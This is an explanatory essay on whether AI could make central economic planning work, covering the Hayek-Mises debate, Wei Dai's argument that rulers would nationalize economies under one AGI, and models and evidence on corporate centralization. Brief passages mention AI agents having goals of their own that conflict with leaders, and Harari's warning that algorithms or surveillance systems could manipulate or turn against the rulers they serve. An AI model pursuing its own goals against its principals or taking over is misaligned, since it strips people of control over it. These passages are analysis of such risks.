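# AI, central planning and rulers' incentives to take control of the economy

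## What would it mean for AI to make a planned economy work?

In a command economy, the state decides what each firm produces and who gets the goods, and enforces these decisions by orders. The Soviet Union ran one for about six decades, and communist governments in Eastern Europe and China built their own after the Second World War. Command economies have usually produced less than market economies. Writers on political power often argue that this loss restrains rulers who would like to control everything, because seizing shops and factories would shrink the economy that pays for their armies and supporters. Advances in artificial intelligence might remove this restraint.

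Suppose the president of a country with 20,000 factories and half a million shops, nearly all of them privately owned, acquires an AI system that can calculate how much grain each mill should buy, how many loaves each bakery should bake and how many drivers each bus company should hire. With it, he could direct every factory and shop, and the country would produce as much in a year as it would have under its private owners. Would he take control, and what would citizens lose if he did?

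Those are political questions, and one can ask them by supposing that the system exists. Whether anyone could build it is a separate question, which economists have argued over for a century. That question needs some attention first, if only to clarify what the supposition involves.

### Ownership, orders and plans

The phrase "taking over the economy" conflates three things a state can do. It can own firms, holding legal title and taking the profits. It can tell managers what to make, whom to hire and where to sell. And it can use central planning, a method in which one centre sets output and allocates inputs for the whole economy, so that the steel mills make the steel that the car plants will need.

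Any of these can exist without the others. The Norwegian state owns most of the oil company Equinor, which sells its oil at market prices. In 1942 the US government ordered carmakers to stop building cars for civilians, but their shareholders kept their shares. Streetwise Professor's blog post *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem* gives the example of electricity. In much of the United States, power companies send a regional operator offers to sell and bids to buy for each location, for intervals as short as five minutes. The operator feeds these into an optimization program, which works out which plants should run and how much power they should supply. So a central algorithm allocates the power, but it uses prices that the participants submit, and the state has not nationalized the power stations.

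Economic centralization is what matters for a ruler's power. It transfers decisions about production, investment and employment from many owners to one authority. A ruler can centralize without AI, either by taking ownership or by giving orders. But rulers have lacked a way to direct everyone at once without giving conflicting orders, such as setting a bakery a quota of loaves while leaving it without flour. An AI planner would make the orders consistent with one another.

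### The efficiency penalty

The efficiency penalty is the share of output lost when an economy runs by command instead of by markets. If the same people, land and machines would produce M under markets and C under command, the penalty is (M − C)/M. A country that would produce 100 under markets and 70 under command has a penalty of 30 percent. Planning viability means that the penalty is close to zero.

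The penalty is measured relative to what markets would have produced, so AI can make a planned economy richer without shrinking the penalty. Suppose AI doubles the planned economy's output, from 70 to 140, and also doubles what markets would have produced, from 100 to 200. The planned economy now produces 40 percent more than markets would have produced without AI, but the penalty is still 30 percent.

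Economists usually trace the penalty to gaps in the centre's knowledge, to the incentives of managers, and to weak discovery of new products.

The argument about knowledge goes back to 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a state that owned all the factories and machines would have no market in them and so no real prices for them. Without those prices, it could not tell an economical way of making something from a wasteful one. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered that a planning board could set the prices itself, raising them for goods that ran short and cutting them for goods that piled up until supply matched demand. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that the board would never have the facts it needed. A single mind or machine can hold general rules, but the Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* explains, in restating Hayek, that much of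 what matters in an economy is knowledge of particular times and places: a farmer knows that one corner of a field drains badly, and a sales rep notices a change in an old client's manner. People often cannot put this "tacit" knowledge into words, but they act on it when they buy and sell, and prices pass the result on to strangers.

Incentives would cause trouble even if every fact could be written down. A centre that sets targets has to ask each manager what his plant can produce. If he truthfully says 1,000 tonnes, that becomes his target, and a single breakdown will make him miss it. If he says 800, he has an easy year, and he has good reason not to beat the target by much, since the centre would then raise it. He also asks for more coal than he needs, in case of a shortage. When every manager does this, the centre is planning with false numbers. Other officials have no reason to lie,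 but no reason to hurry either. Free Market Alternative (2025), a blog, repeats a story from the Soviet economists Shmelev and Popov about animal pelts that rotted in warehouses because the state was buying more than industry could use. The responsible ministry twice asked the price committee to lower the price, but the committee had not decided. The blog concludes that the officials had the information and lacked a motive to act on it. That is one reading, but the committee also had 24 million other prices to manage, so even a conscientious committee might have been just as slow.

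A planned economy would also need a way to make discoveries. Hayek later argued that much economic knowledge does not exist until somebody takes a risk and the public responds. The Cosmos Institute illustrates this with the Walkman, which Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched in 1979 against the objections of the rest of his company, whose surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. In a market economy, many people can take such risks with their own or their investors' money, whereas in a command economy an innovator needs permission from an authority that has little to gain from a gamble. This weakness compounds over time. Even if an economy allocates its existing goods perfectly, growing at 2 percent a year instead of 3 leaves it nearly 40 percent poorer after fifty years than it would have been.

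### What AI might reduce

AI bears most directly on the gaps in the centre's knowledge, which are the subject of the current dispute. In August 2026 Martin Sandbu, the European economics commentator of the Financial Times, reopened the case for planning. *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), a notice from INDEP, a network of advocates of democratic planning, carries an extract in which he suggests that AI could serve a socialist planned economy that "was never remotely realistic — until now". His main claim, which Streetwise Professor quotes in order to attack it, is that AI might dispense with prices by predicting who wants what, and who can make it at what cost, better than prices could ever summarize.

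The hope that technology could make a planned economy work is older than AI. Lange later described the market as a pre-electronic computing device. The Soviet scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network for planning in 1962, but the authorities balked at the cost. Chile's socialist government tried to coordinate production by telex in the early 1970s, until the 1973 coup ended the attempt. Machines can now learn from speech, images and behaviour, which at least seems to offer a way to capture tacit knowledge. Acemoglu (2023) thought that AI might have changed the terms of Hayek's argument for this sort of reason, and the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig have made a related case about machines that codify what workers know.

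In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib draw a useful distinction between aggregating information and eliciting it. Aggregating means combining facts that somebody has already recorded, and they accept that technology makes this easier to do without markets. Eliciting means getting the information out of people in the first place. A shopper who chooses among six kinds of bread at six prices reveals a preference that she might not have been able to state in a questionnaire. They also take from Hayek the stronger view that she had no preference to reveal until she chose.

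Streetwise Professor objects that an AI learning what people want from millions of market transactions will lose its data once it replaces the market, because the transactions will stop. The post adds that firms already struggle to find out what their own employees know, and design their pay schemes and accounts partly to learn it. Cafe Hayek (2026), an economics blog, quotes an AI company that agrees. The company, Thinking Machines, cites Hayek and says that planning fails because productive knowledge is local, fleeting and private, and that more intelligence at the centre does not help.

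This argument seems right against a planner who abolishes prices. It has less force against one who keeps the shops open, puts prices on the goods and watches what sells, as Lange's board would have done, because consumers would still reveal their tastes. Valuing machines and raw materials would be harder, since nobody would be bidding for them with their own money and the planner would have to rely on reports from the plants. The critics may also be too confident about what AI can never learn. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who developed the idea of tacit knowledge, used driving as an example of a skill that no theory could replace, and the Cosmos Institute concedes that cars now drive themselves. It answers that judging a borrower across a desk differs in kind from steering a car, which may be true, though people once said something similar about driving.

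More computing power does little by itself to solve the incentive problems of central planning. *Max*, a thought experiment about an AI planner with unlimited computing power, concludes that a plan that fixes quantities would still face the old problem of managers' incentives, while a plan that works through prices might avoid it. Its preferred design keeps markets and has the AI add a tax or subsidy to each price. A ruler would then have less direct command over firms, but the ability to set a separate tax on every product would still give them considerable power.

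The conclusion about managers assumes that the managers are people. Labour-replacing AI, meaning AI and robots that do most paid work more cheaply than people, could run both the plants and the plan, and it would have no bonus to protect. But it would have to reliably do what the centre wants. Goldstein and Salib point out that AI agents may have goals of their own, which would bring them into conflict with leaders, much as happens with human subordinates. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, doubt that even human-level AI would lead to a bureaucracy without people.

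Discovery looks like the hardest of the three for a planner. APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a reply to Sandbu from a Dutch pension investor, accepts that AI might solve today's information problem, such as how many shoes a country needs and who can make them cheaply, and that AI can run experiments. But it questions who would choose the experiments and decide when a failed one deserves another try. In a market, millions of firms, investors and customers make these decisions separately. A planner could imitate this by funding many rival teams, but the ruler would then have to tolerate projects he dislikes and let his favourites fail.

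Market economies would have AI too. Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025) argues that as firms and households hand their decisions to AI systems, the economy becomes more complex, so planning becomes harder even as AI makes planners more capable. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to improve markets by making deals cheaper to strike and enforce. They also argue that, under ideal conditions, competitive markets reach an allocation in which no planner can make one person better off without making another worse off, so even a perfect AI planner could do little better than match them. They offer this as a reason to keep markets. But a ruler who wants control for its own sake only needs planning to match markets, because he could then take control without making the economy perform worse.

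### How far present AI is from running an economy

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced it, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, partly because the testers had also improved the software around the models. The rise was very fast, but the agents' work on most projects was still below a professional standard. Models have improved since then, and in November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported gains in coding, reasoning and vision. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including Fable 5.2, on real tasks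 from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

People also still have to check the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. A planner that depended on human checkers would bring back officials with their own reasons to lie or slack.

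A freelance project also comes with a client who has already decided what he wants, whereas a planner has to decide what is worth making. A small test of that began in Stockholm in April 2026, when the startup Andon Labs put an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in the first weeks Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and secured a permit for outdoor seating. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and it ordered too much bread on some days and too late on others. Andon Labs suspected that old orders had dropped out of the model's working memory. The café took in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget, some of it on setting up. One café is weak evidence, and plenty of human owners fail at the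 same business. But the problem continued after the opening costs had been paid. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the cost of running the AI matched or exceeded the takings.

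## Why do some writers expect rulers to take over the economy once AI can run it?

AI cannot yet run a country's economy, but several writers have asked what governments would do with an AI that could, and some expect a state takeover. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, makes the most explicit argument. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) argues from the internal politics of large companies to the nationalization of everything. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

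### One AI in place of many employees

Dai starts with the economic advantages of size. A firm that designs an engine once can spread the cost over every car it sells, and a telephone network becomes more useful to each customer as more people join. Monopolies in different industries can also gain by merging. Suppose a steel monopoly can make one more tonne for $400 but charges $600, and a car monopoly could turn that tonne into something worth $500. The carmaker won't buy it, and the economy loses $100 of value. If one owner had both companies, the car division would get the steel at cost and use it.

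Companies stop growing anyway, because the work of coordinating people grows faster than their number. Ten employees make 45 pairs who might have to agree on something, and a hundred make 4,950. The people in a company also want different things, which matters more for Dai's argument. Managers hide bad news, owners pay auditors to find it, and staff spend time looking busy. At some size these problems outweigh the gains from growth.

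The employees could instead be copies of one AI that is "intent-aligned" to the chief executive, meaning that it tries to do what he wants. A copy managing a plant would report the plant's capacity truthfully because it has no interests of its own to protect, whereas a human manager would understate it. Dai concludes that such a company could grow far beyond present limits. Considering only output, he sees no reason why copies of one AGI should not control everything.

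He expects some governments to notice this too. As soon as they could, they would nationalize all their productive resources and put them under one AGI, perhaps one loyal to a supreme leader. They would then outcompete countries that refused to do the same.

Parts of the argument predate Dai's post. A reader of the post pointed out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written in *Superintelligence* that an AI's parts need not have preferences of their own, and so could avoid much of the inefficiency of human organizations. Dai recalled a paper by Carl Shulman on computer emulations of human brains. Shulman thought that a country that let self-sacrificing copies do its work might quickly gain economic and military dominance, and that other countries might abandon their rules against the practice to keep up.

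The researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave further reasons in a 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sensors everywhere could send data to one centre, much as Tesla's cars already do with driving data. The planning AI could also be orders of magnitude larger than the AIs that carry out the plan, whereas a chief executive's brain is no bigger than a clerk's. But they too thought that a more complex economy would offset some of these gains, and Erdil guessed that central planning would still not be the best arrangement. Patel suggested that Apple, with its present staff and computers, could perhaps plan the economy of the ancient city of Uruk, but not today's world economy.

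### The replies to Dai

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, discussed the argument with Dai in the comments on the post. He found it "quite compelling", provided that people could build human-level AGI and align it to one person. But he doubted that conflicting interests were the only problem with large organizations. His difficulty in the large companies where he had worked was that the plan was too big and complicated for him to understand, not that he disagreed with it, and loyal copies might have the same difficulty.

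Dai answered with an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. Each division would work like a separate company, and the head office would step in only in the rare cases where coordination brings gains, such as getting divisions to charge each other efficient prices. This is a large concession, because an economy of divisions that keep their own accounts and trade at internal prices looks more like Oskar Lange's socialism with prices than like Soviet planning. One owner would still control the whole economy, and that is what matters politically. But even with perfectly loyal workers, the economy might not need a detailed central plan.

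Shah then pointed out that the divisions would no longer compete with outside firms, so nobody would learn which methods worked better by watching some firms fail. Dai replied that the owner could close a division that made losses. Shah said that works if another division can take over, but not if each has become the only supplier in its field. He guessed that losing this competition would do little harm, but the harm could be large if discovering better methods depends on having rivals, as many economists believe.

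They also disagreed about who would do the centralizing. Shah thought that existing laws would keep stopping companies from becoming too powerful. He worried mainly about stable authoritarian regimes, where the government gains control of the economy and the people lose control of the government. He counted governments that win every election through highly effective AI propaganda among these regimes. A democracy that owned everything seemed acceptable to him as long as the people really held power, though voters may find it hard to dismiss a government that also employs them. Dai thought that countries limit monopolies partly because monopolies make their economies less efficient, and that countries would face the opposite pressure once a single owner became more efficient. He conceded that public fear of concentrated power would remain a reason to limit monopolies in countries where public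 opinion affects policy.

### Falling behind and wanting control

In Dai's scenario, a government may take over the economy because it fears falling behind other states or because its ruler wants more control. People who worry about AI and power are divided in a similar way. Rose Hadshar, who wrote *Extreme power concentration* (2025) for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, notes in the post introducing it that some mostly fear people who set out to seize power, while others fear economic forces that concentrate power without anyone intending it.

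Fear of falling behind gives countries a reason to adopt central planning only if planning outperforms markets. If a country could raise its output from 100 to 120 by switching, its neighbours would have a reason to follow, but they would lose nothing if its output stayed at 100. Shah asked what would happen to countries that did not follow, since a firm that falls behind goes bankrupt but a poor country can stay poor for centuries. Dai first answered that inefficient countries would have little say in how humanity settled the universe. Shah objected that governments would act on this argument only if they had thought of it and believed it. Dai then pointed to more immediate pressures, including prestige, diplomatic influence and war. Shah accepted that direct military competition would push countries to centralize.

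The strength of the pressure depends on whether central control raises output once or makes it grow faster. A single gain of 20 percent would not let Belgium threaten Germany. But Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to bring growth of around 30 percent a year, and at such rates small differences in growth add up quickly. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 30 percent a year while the other grows at 25 percent, the first will be twice as large after about 18 years.

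Even then, rulers might only be under pressure to automate the economy, not to take it over. According to the summary of Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligence will have enormous economic and military advantages. Private companies could build that economy, and the state could tax them to pay for its army. The race to build it is a reason to nationalize only if state-owned robots would produce more than private ones, or if private owners would build too slowly.

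*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that more powerful AI does not force anyone to accept centralized control, because people and legislators can choose how much efficiency to give up for individual autonomy. This seems right for a country that would only fall behind others in national income, but it is less reassuring for one whose neighbour is using a larger economy to build a larger army.

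A ruler who wants control for its own sake may accept planning that is less efficient than markets. If he would produce 100 under markets and 97 under command, competition gives him no reason to switch, but he may accept losing 3 to gain control. He needs an AI that obeys him rather than its makers, and enough force to take the firms from their owners. Even then, a better planner will change his mind only if the lost output was what had stopped him, and not if, for example, he held back because his generals own half the factories. Dai came close to this motive when he wrote that authoritarian governments would "naturally gravitate" towards centralization, but he did not ask what had kept them from centralizing further before.

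### The old handicap of centralized regimes

Governments might also centralize because they wrongly believe that planning works. Dai recalled that many people in the West had favoured central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to outperform theirs. He admitted that this was also a warning to anyone who, like him, uses theory to predict the future. The neuroscientist Nicholas Wright had made a related point in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Reshape the Global Order* (2018). He wrote that "digital authoritarianism" might fail in the long run, but that governments would try it if it looked plausible, and that their attempts could last a long time, just as communism and fascism collapsed only after thorough trials.

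Wright's larger claim is that AI lets a government repress its people and still grow rich. For decades, most political theorists had believed that a government had to free its people to grow rich. With AI, a state can censor political discussion while letting through the information that businesses need, and it can combine bank statements, medical records and phone data to predict who will cause trouble. Wright discusses planning in one paragraph, citing Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, for the view that central authorities with enough information can direct the economy by predicting market forces. The rest of the argument might even suggest that rulers have less need to take over firms, because they can watch everyone cheaply while private firms make the country rich.

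In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) makes a more general argument, treating democracy and dictatorship as two systems for processing data. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate them in one place. In the twentieth century nobody could process all that information fast enough in one place, which Harari gives as one reason the Soviet economy lagged far behind the American one. He argues that AI could make concentrating information an advantage, because machine learning improves with more data. For example, a government that made all its citizens have their DNA sequenced and share their medical records would have a large advantage in medical research over a society that kept such data private.

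That example works for medicine but not for bakeries. A laboratory can read a genome from a drop of blood, but a planner still has to find out from shoppers what they want and from factories how much they can really produce. A state could also pool every medical record in the country while leaving the clinics in private hands. Democracy Digest's notice of *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* quotes Harari's proposed remedy, which is to prevent data from being concentrated in too few hands and to keep distributed processing more efficient than centralized processing. Keeping distributed processing more efficient would protect against a government that cares about efficiency, but not against a ruler who will give up efficiency for control.

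Harari has since become less sure that AI helps dictators. In 2018 he wrote that AI would "probably always obey its human masters". In a later interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says that dictatorships are far more vulnerable than democracies to a takeover by algorithms, since an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press. Deccan Herald's *Will AI shape our political future*, a review of his 2024 book *Nexus*, describes a similar danger from surveillance systems, which could become powerful enough to act against the autocrat they were meant to protect.

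Dai's single AGI would be an extreme case, since one system would run the farms, the power stations and the factories that supply the army. A cautious ruler might prefer several systems that check one another, but that would bring back some of the coordination costs that the single AGI was supposed to remove.

### A takeover that nobody decides on

Control of the economy could also become concentrated without any government setting out to seize it. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), by the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho, describes how this might happen in the United States. Carvalho calls the scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. In this scenario, AI companies need land, electricity and data, but the law restricts their access. The government grants them exemptions because it wants to stay ahead of China and needs growth to pay for the pensions and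 health care it has promised. It then funds and favours the few companies most likely to reach AGI first. It also has to guard them, because a trained model is a set of numbers that a spy could steal remotely. Eventually the boundary between the AI industry and the security state disappears, creating a partnership that Carvalho calls the "AI complex".

The partnership then absorbs other industries. Government backing lets its companies raise money more cheaply, so they can buy energy suppliers, chip makers and land. They can also take profits from other firms without buying them. For example, an accounting firm might dismiss most of its staff and rebuild its work around a leading AI model, after which the model's supplier doubles the price. The firm cannot easily rehire, and if the few other suppliers have agreed to charge the same, most of its profit goes to the supplier. Economists call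 this the hold-up problem. Carvalho expects it to affect office work such as accounting and customer support first, and physical industries once robots are good enough.

The partnership would not need AI to plan the economy. It would have power because it controlled something every firm needs, and it could punish a firm or a critic by denying access. Carvalho adds that the danger would grow if an authoritarian state took over the system, and that elites who no longer need workers would have less reason to bargain with them. But this path depends on a few companies keeping a lead that others cannot cheaply match. Carvalho thought this had become less likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model whose release suggested that advanced AI could cost much less than people had supposed. If small firms could run AGI on their own computers, nobody could control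 them by threatening to withhold it. Governments might still restrict advanced AI on security grounds, which would legally protect the leading companies from competition.

### Would central control choke discovery?

Dai's argument assumes that a centralized economy would keep up with the invention of new products and methods. The Oxford economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey thinks it would not. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), he argues that central control suits countries that are catching up, because they know what to copy, but becomes an obstacle when they have to invent. The Soviet Union built Zelenograd, on the edge of Moscow, as its answer to Silicon Valley. Government officials directed the work there, while engineers in California moved between start-ups trying many things at once.

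Frey finds the same pattern in Japan, which had a market economy. Japanese carmakers worked so closely with their suppliers that by 1980 their workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones. Roughly two-thirds of Japanese research went into improving processes. When the computer industry turned to software and the internet, those close ties kept new companies out, and Japan's progress stalled.

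He expects AI to follow this pattern too, so he thinks leaving it to a few national champions would be a mistake. As evidence that size is not enough, he notes that language models grew 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 but still scored only about 5 percent on ARC, a test of reasoning. A model trained in 1633, he writes, would have put the Earth at the centre of the universe. He repeated his conclusion in the World Economic Forum's *An Oxford professor on AI’s potential for humanity* (2026), where he said that AI research needs new ideas and "more decentralization".

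The test scores are out of date, and so is much of the argument that machines cannot explore. If AI did the research as well, a planner would not need inventors who are free to quit and found rival firms, because it could start a thousand research teams by copying one. But the copies might share the same blind spots, so the planner would want different models with different approaches. Laboratories, steel and patients for drug trials would also still be scarce, so it would still matter who chose the experiments. Officials in Moscow chose them for Zelenograd, and a ruler, or an AI trained to please him, might choose no better. Frey's argument about institutions is therefore stronger than his argument about machines.

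The claim that central control slows discovery counts mainly against the fear of falling behind. If the claim is right, a state that centralizes will not outgrow its rivals for long, and they need not copy it. A ruler who wants control may not care, since the harm comes years later, perhaps under his successor. In the meantime he can copy what freer countries invent, which Frey thinks centralized states do well. Frey sees both China and the United States moving towards more central control and less competition, though he expects this to reduce innovation in both.

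### A case for state ownership

Charlie Guthmann, in *In Defense of ASI Socialism* (2026), thinks a great loss of efficiency would be worth accepting for the sake of ordinary citizens. He would prefer AI development to stop before artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. If it does not, he wants the state to take long-term control of capital from all individuals just before ASI arrives, then hand control to the ASI under a constitution that requires equal distribution. He fears that otherwise people who happened to earn or inherit a lot of money beforehand will own galaxies and control politics. He compares citizens under his plan to zoo gorillas, whose keepers do not give the strongest extra bananas.

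He argues that even if this socialism were 1 percent as efficient as capitalism with ASI, it would give everyone a very good standard of living. This holds if the economy grows enough. For example, if markets with ASI would produce a thousand times as much per person as today, a planned economy that was 1 percent as efficient would still produce ten times as much as today. With that much wealth, a ruler could waste most of what his country might produce and still pay his army, so he might centralize even though planning remained far worse than markets. He would be safe, however, only if no hostile neighbour had kept its markets and become a hundred times richer than his own country.

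Guthmann says he has no strong view on whether such a system could avoid corruption. One commenter, Ryan-Baylon, called the proposal enlightened despotism by a ruler nobody could contest. Guthmann replied that leaving things alone might be no less authoritarian if extreme inequality left him unable to afford to live on Earth. Another commenter, David Mathers, restated the idea as keeping capitalism but making everyone a capitalist. That would be a different plan, because citizens with their own shares would not depend on a single owner. Under Guthmann's version, a few officials would temporarily hold all the country's capital and the most powerful AI ever built, and would then have to give both away.

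## Would companies centralize control as well?

A ruler could take control of the economy more easily if private companies had already centralized it. If three chains owned every bakery in his country, he could control the bread supply through three head offices. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, use a mathematical model to explain why AI might lead companies to centralize. They expect firms to grow, industries to become more concentrated and local managers to lose some of their freedom to decide.

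### A headquarters and two cafés

The simplest version of the model has a headquarters (H), two local managers (M1 and M2) and two assets (a1 and a2), which could be cafés. Under decentralized ownership, each manager owns her own café, and under centralized ownership, H owns both.

Ownership matters because contracts cannot cover everything. A manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can specify how well she should learn it. She will make the effort only if it improves her share when the three parties later divide the income. They divide it by the Shapley value, which gives each party the income it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the three could join. The two managers cannot work together without H.

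The result depends on two numbers. Local autonomy, α (alpha), is the value of a manager's extra effort when she has her café but not H, as a fraction of its value when she has both. It lies between 0 and 1. The coordination multiplier, λ (lambda), is the factor by which the value of extra effort is multiplied when H can use both cafés together instead of one. It is at least 1.

Suppose an evening of learning adds $60 to income when a manager works with H and her own café. If α is 0.2, it adds $12 when she works alone. If λ is 2, it adds $120 when she works with H and H owns both cafés. The Shapley value gives a weight of one sixth to the gain when she works with only H, and one half to the gain when she works alone. The gain when everyone takes part is the same under either kind of ownership, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If she owns her café, the evening earns her a sixth of $60 plus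 half of $12, which is $16. If H owns both cafés, it earns her a sixth of $120, which is $20, and nothing for working alone, because she would have no café to work in. She therefore makes more effort under central ownership. H also invests more when it owns the cafés.

In general, central ownership gives the managers more reason to invest if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, or

λ > 1 + 3α.

When α is 0.2, the condition requires λ to exceed 1.6. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may still produce more at a lower λ if H's investments matter much more than the managers' investments.

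### Knowledge and capacity

This result leaves out Hayek's objection, so Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add the manager's local knowledge as a second asset in each café. Without it, the café produces nothing. As long as that knowledge stays in her head, H cannot run the café without her, so owning the café gives H no extra reason to invest. But H's ownership takes away what the manager could have earned alone. Decentralized ownership then always produces more, however large λ is.

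AI changes the result if it can turn her knowledge into data that H can own. The headquarters of a supermarket chain, for example, might use sales records and machine learning to find out which customers are loyal to peppermint ice cream, something only the local shopkeeper used to know. The knowledge and the café can then change hands together, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

H must also be able to use what it has learned. In the larger version of the model there are N managers, each with one asset, and H can process at most K of them. Only those K assets bring the gains from coordination. If the managers are alike, central ownership produces more when

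λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose a chain has 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can process only 10 of them, central ownership is worthwhile only if λ exceeds about 12, meaning that coordination makes each manager's effort more than about 12 times as valuable. The threshold falls to about 2.4 if headquarters can process 50 cafés, and to about 1.2 if it can process all 100. Better computers could therefore make central ownership worthwhile even if nothing about the cafés had changed.

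The comparison is only between full centralization and none, though. A headquarters that could manage only ten of the hundred cafés might buy ten and leave the other ninety to their owners. Real companies would probably centralize gradually, as their capacity to manage more businesses grew.

Capacity may also stop growing if people have to approve the important decisions. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models a manager who can hand routine coordination to AI but must still give each subordinate some attention. If each subordinate takes a tenth of her time, she can supervise ten. If AI reduces that to the 2 percent needed for serious decisions, she can supervise fifty, but further progress in AI doesn't raise that number. Farach assumes this minimum and does not measure it. To exceed the limit it sets, a headquarters would have to let the AI make serious decisions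 itself.

### What has happened in companies so far

Central control of shops is older than modern AI. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of the American cookie chain Mrs. Fields sent each store instructions on when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. From 1987, Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers chose what each store stocked. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest American retailers had less than 15 percent of the market in the 1970s and have over 40 percent now. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. Across American private industry, the share of the four largest firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

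Most of this happened before companies had anything like today's AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say the trend need not continue as AI improves. The figures do not isolate the effect of technology. Mergers, cheap borrowing and weak competition policy could also have helped large firms grow. Studies find that firms spending heavily on computing grow larger, but large firms can also afford more computing.

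National figures can also mislead about competition. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on bottlenecks in the supply of AI, cites research showing that concentration rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 while it fell locally. When a national chain opens in a town with two independent grocers, its national share rises, but the town's shoppers gain a third shop. A ruler might care more about the national figure, because it shows how few owners he has to deal with.

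A newer study, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), counts business relationships between companies in the AI supply chain and finds that they became more concentrated from December 2022 to June 2026. Relationships in chips and computing are as concentrated as if about 18 companies shared them equally, and those in AI models as if about 28 did. Weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration. The study covers companies that supply AI, not those that use it, such as bakeries and banks.

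Market shares also don't show who makes the decisions inside a firm. The best evidence on that comes from a study of more than 25,000 American manufacturing plants, *Predictive analytics and centralization of authority* (Labro, Lang and Omartian, 2023). Plants that relied more on predictive analytics, software that forecasts from past data, left fewer decisions to local managers. An earlier version, *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, compares 2010 with 2015, so the software was much simpler than today's. Some retailers now go further. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a seller of car parts that uses a model to choose which of nearly half a million parts to stock in thousands of stores, each with room for about 25,000, and allows only a handful of managers to overrule it.

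Other studies have found signs of decentralization instead. Lehmann (2026), in *HR analytics*, found that Swiss organizations that analyse data about their staff leave more decisions to lower levels. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* found that firms that adopted software for organizing shared work then hired fewer managers per worker and more often advertised for people who could work in decentralized settings.

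Several studies find that companies with more AI have fewer levels of management. Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, reconstructed the hierarchies of more than 3,100 listed American companies from employees' online résumés for 2016 to 2023. Hierarchies became flatter after companies adopted AI, though the estimates were significant only at the 10 percent level. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* likewise found more junior staff and fewer middle managers and senior staff in firms that invested in AI. Neither result shows who makes the decisions in these flatter companies. A company that dismisses its regional managers might give its shop managers more freedom, or it might send them instructions from headquarters. There is still little evidence that today's AI takes discretion away from local managers.

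### Why decisions might stay local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why some decisions would stay local. Rare situations leave little data to learn from, and some customers have unusual tastes. Distance also causes delays. A signal takes about 4 to 21 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to steer itself, and a trading program or a military drone may not be able to wait even milliseconds. Laws may block mergers or require a human pilot or judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical limits to affect a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. Delays would rarely matter to ordinary businesses such as bakeries, so they would do little to protect those businesses from central control.

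The economist Avi Goldfarb argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the model, that AI could spread knowledge outwards instead of centralizing it. Much of a franchise's knowledge about marketing and supply is held at headquarters, while its local managers follow a manual. Goldfarb argues that AI could help a local restaurant owner forecast demand and manage stock as well as the franchise does, so that she no longer needs it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could spread this way, but still expect central ownership to prevail where coordination matters a great deal.

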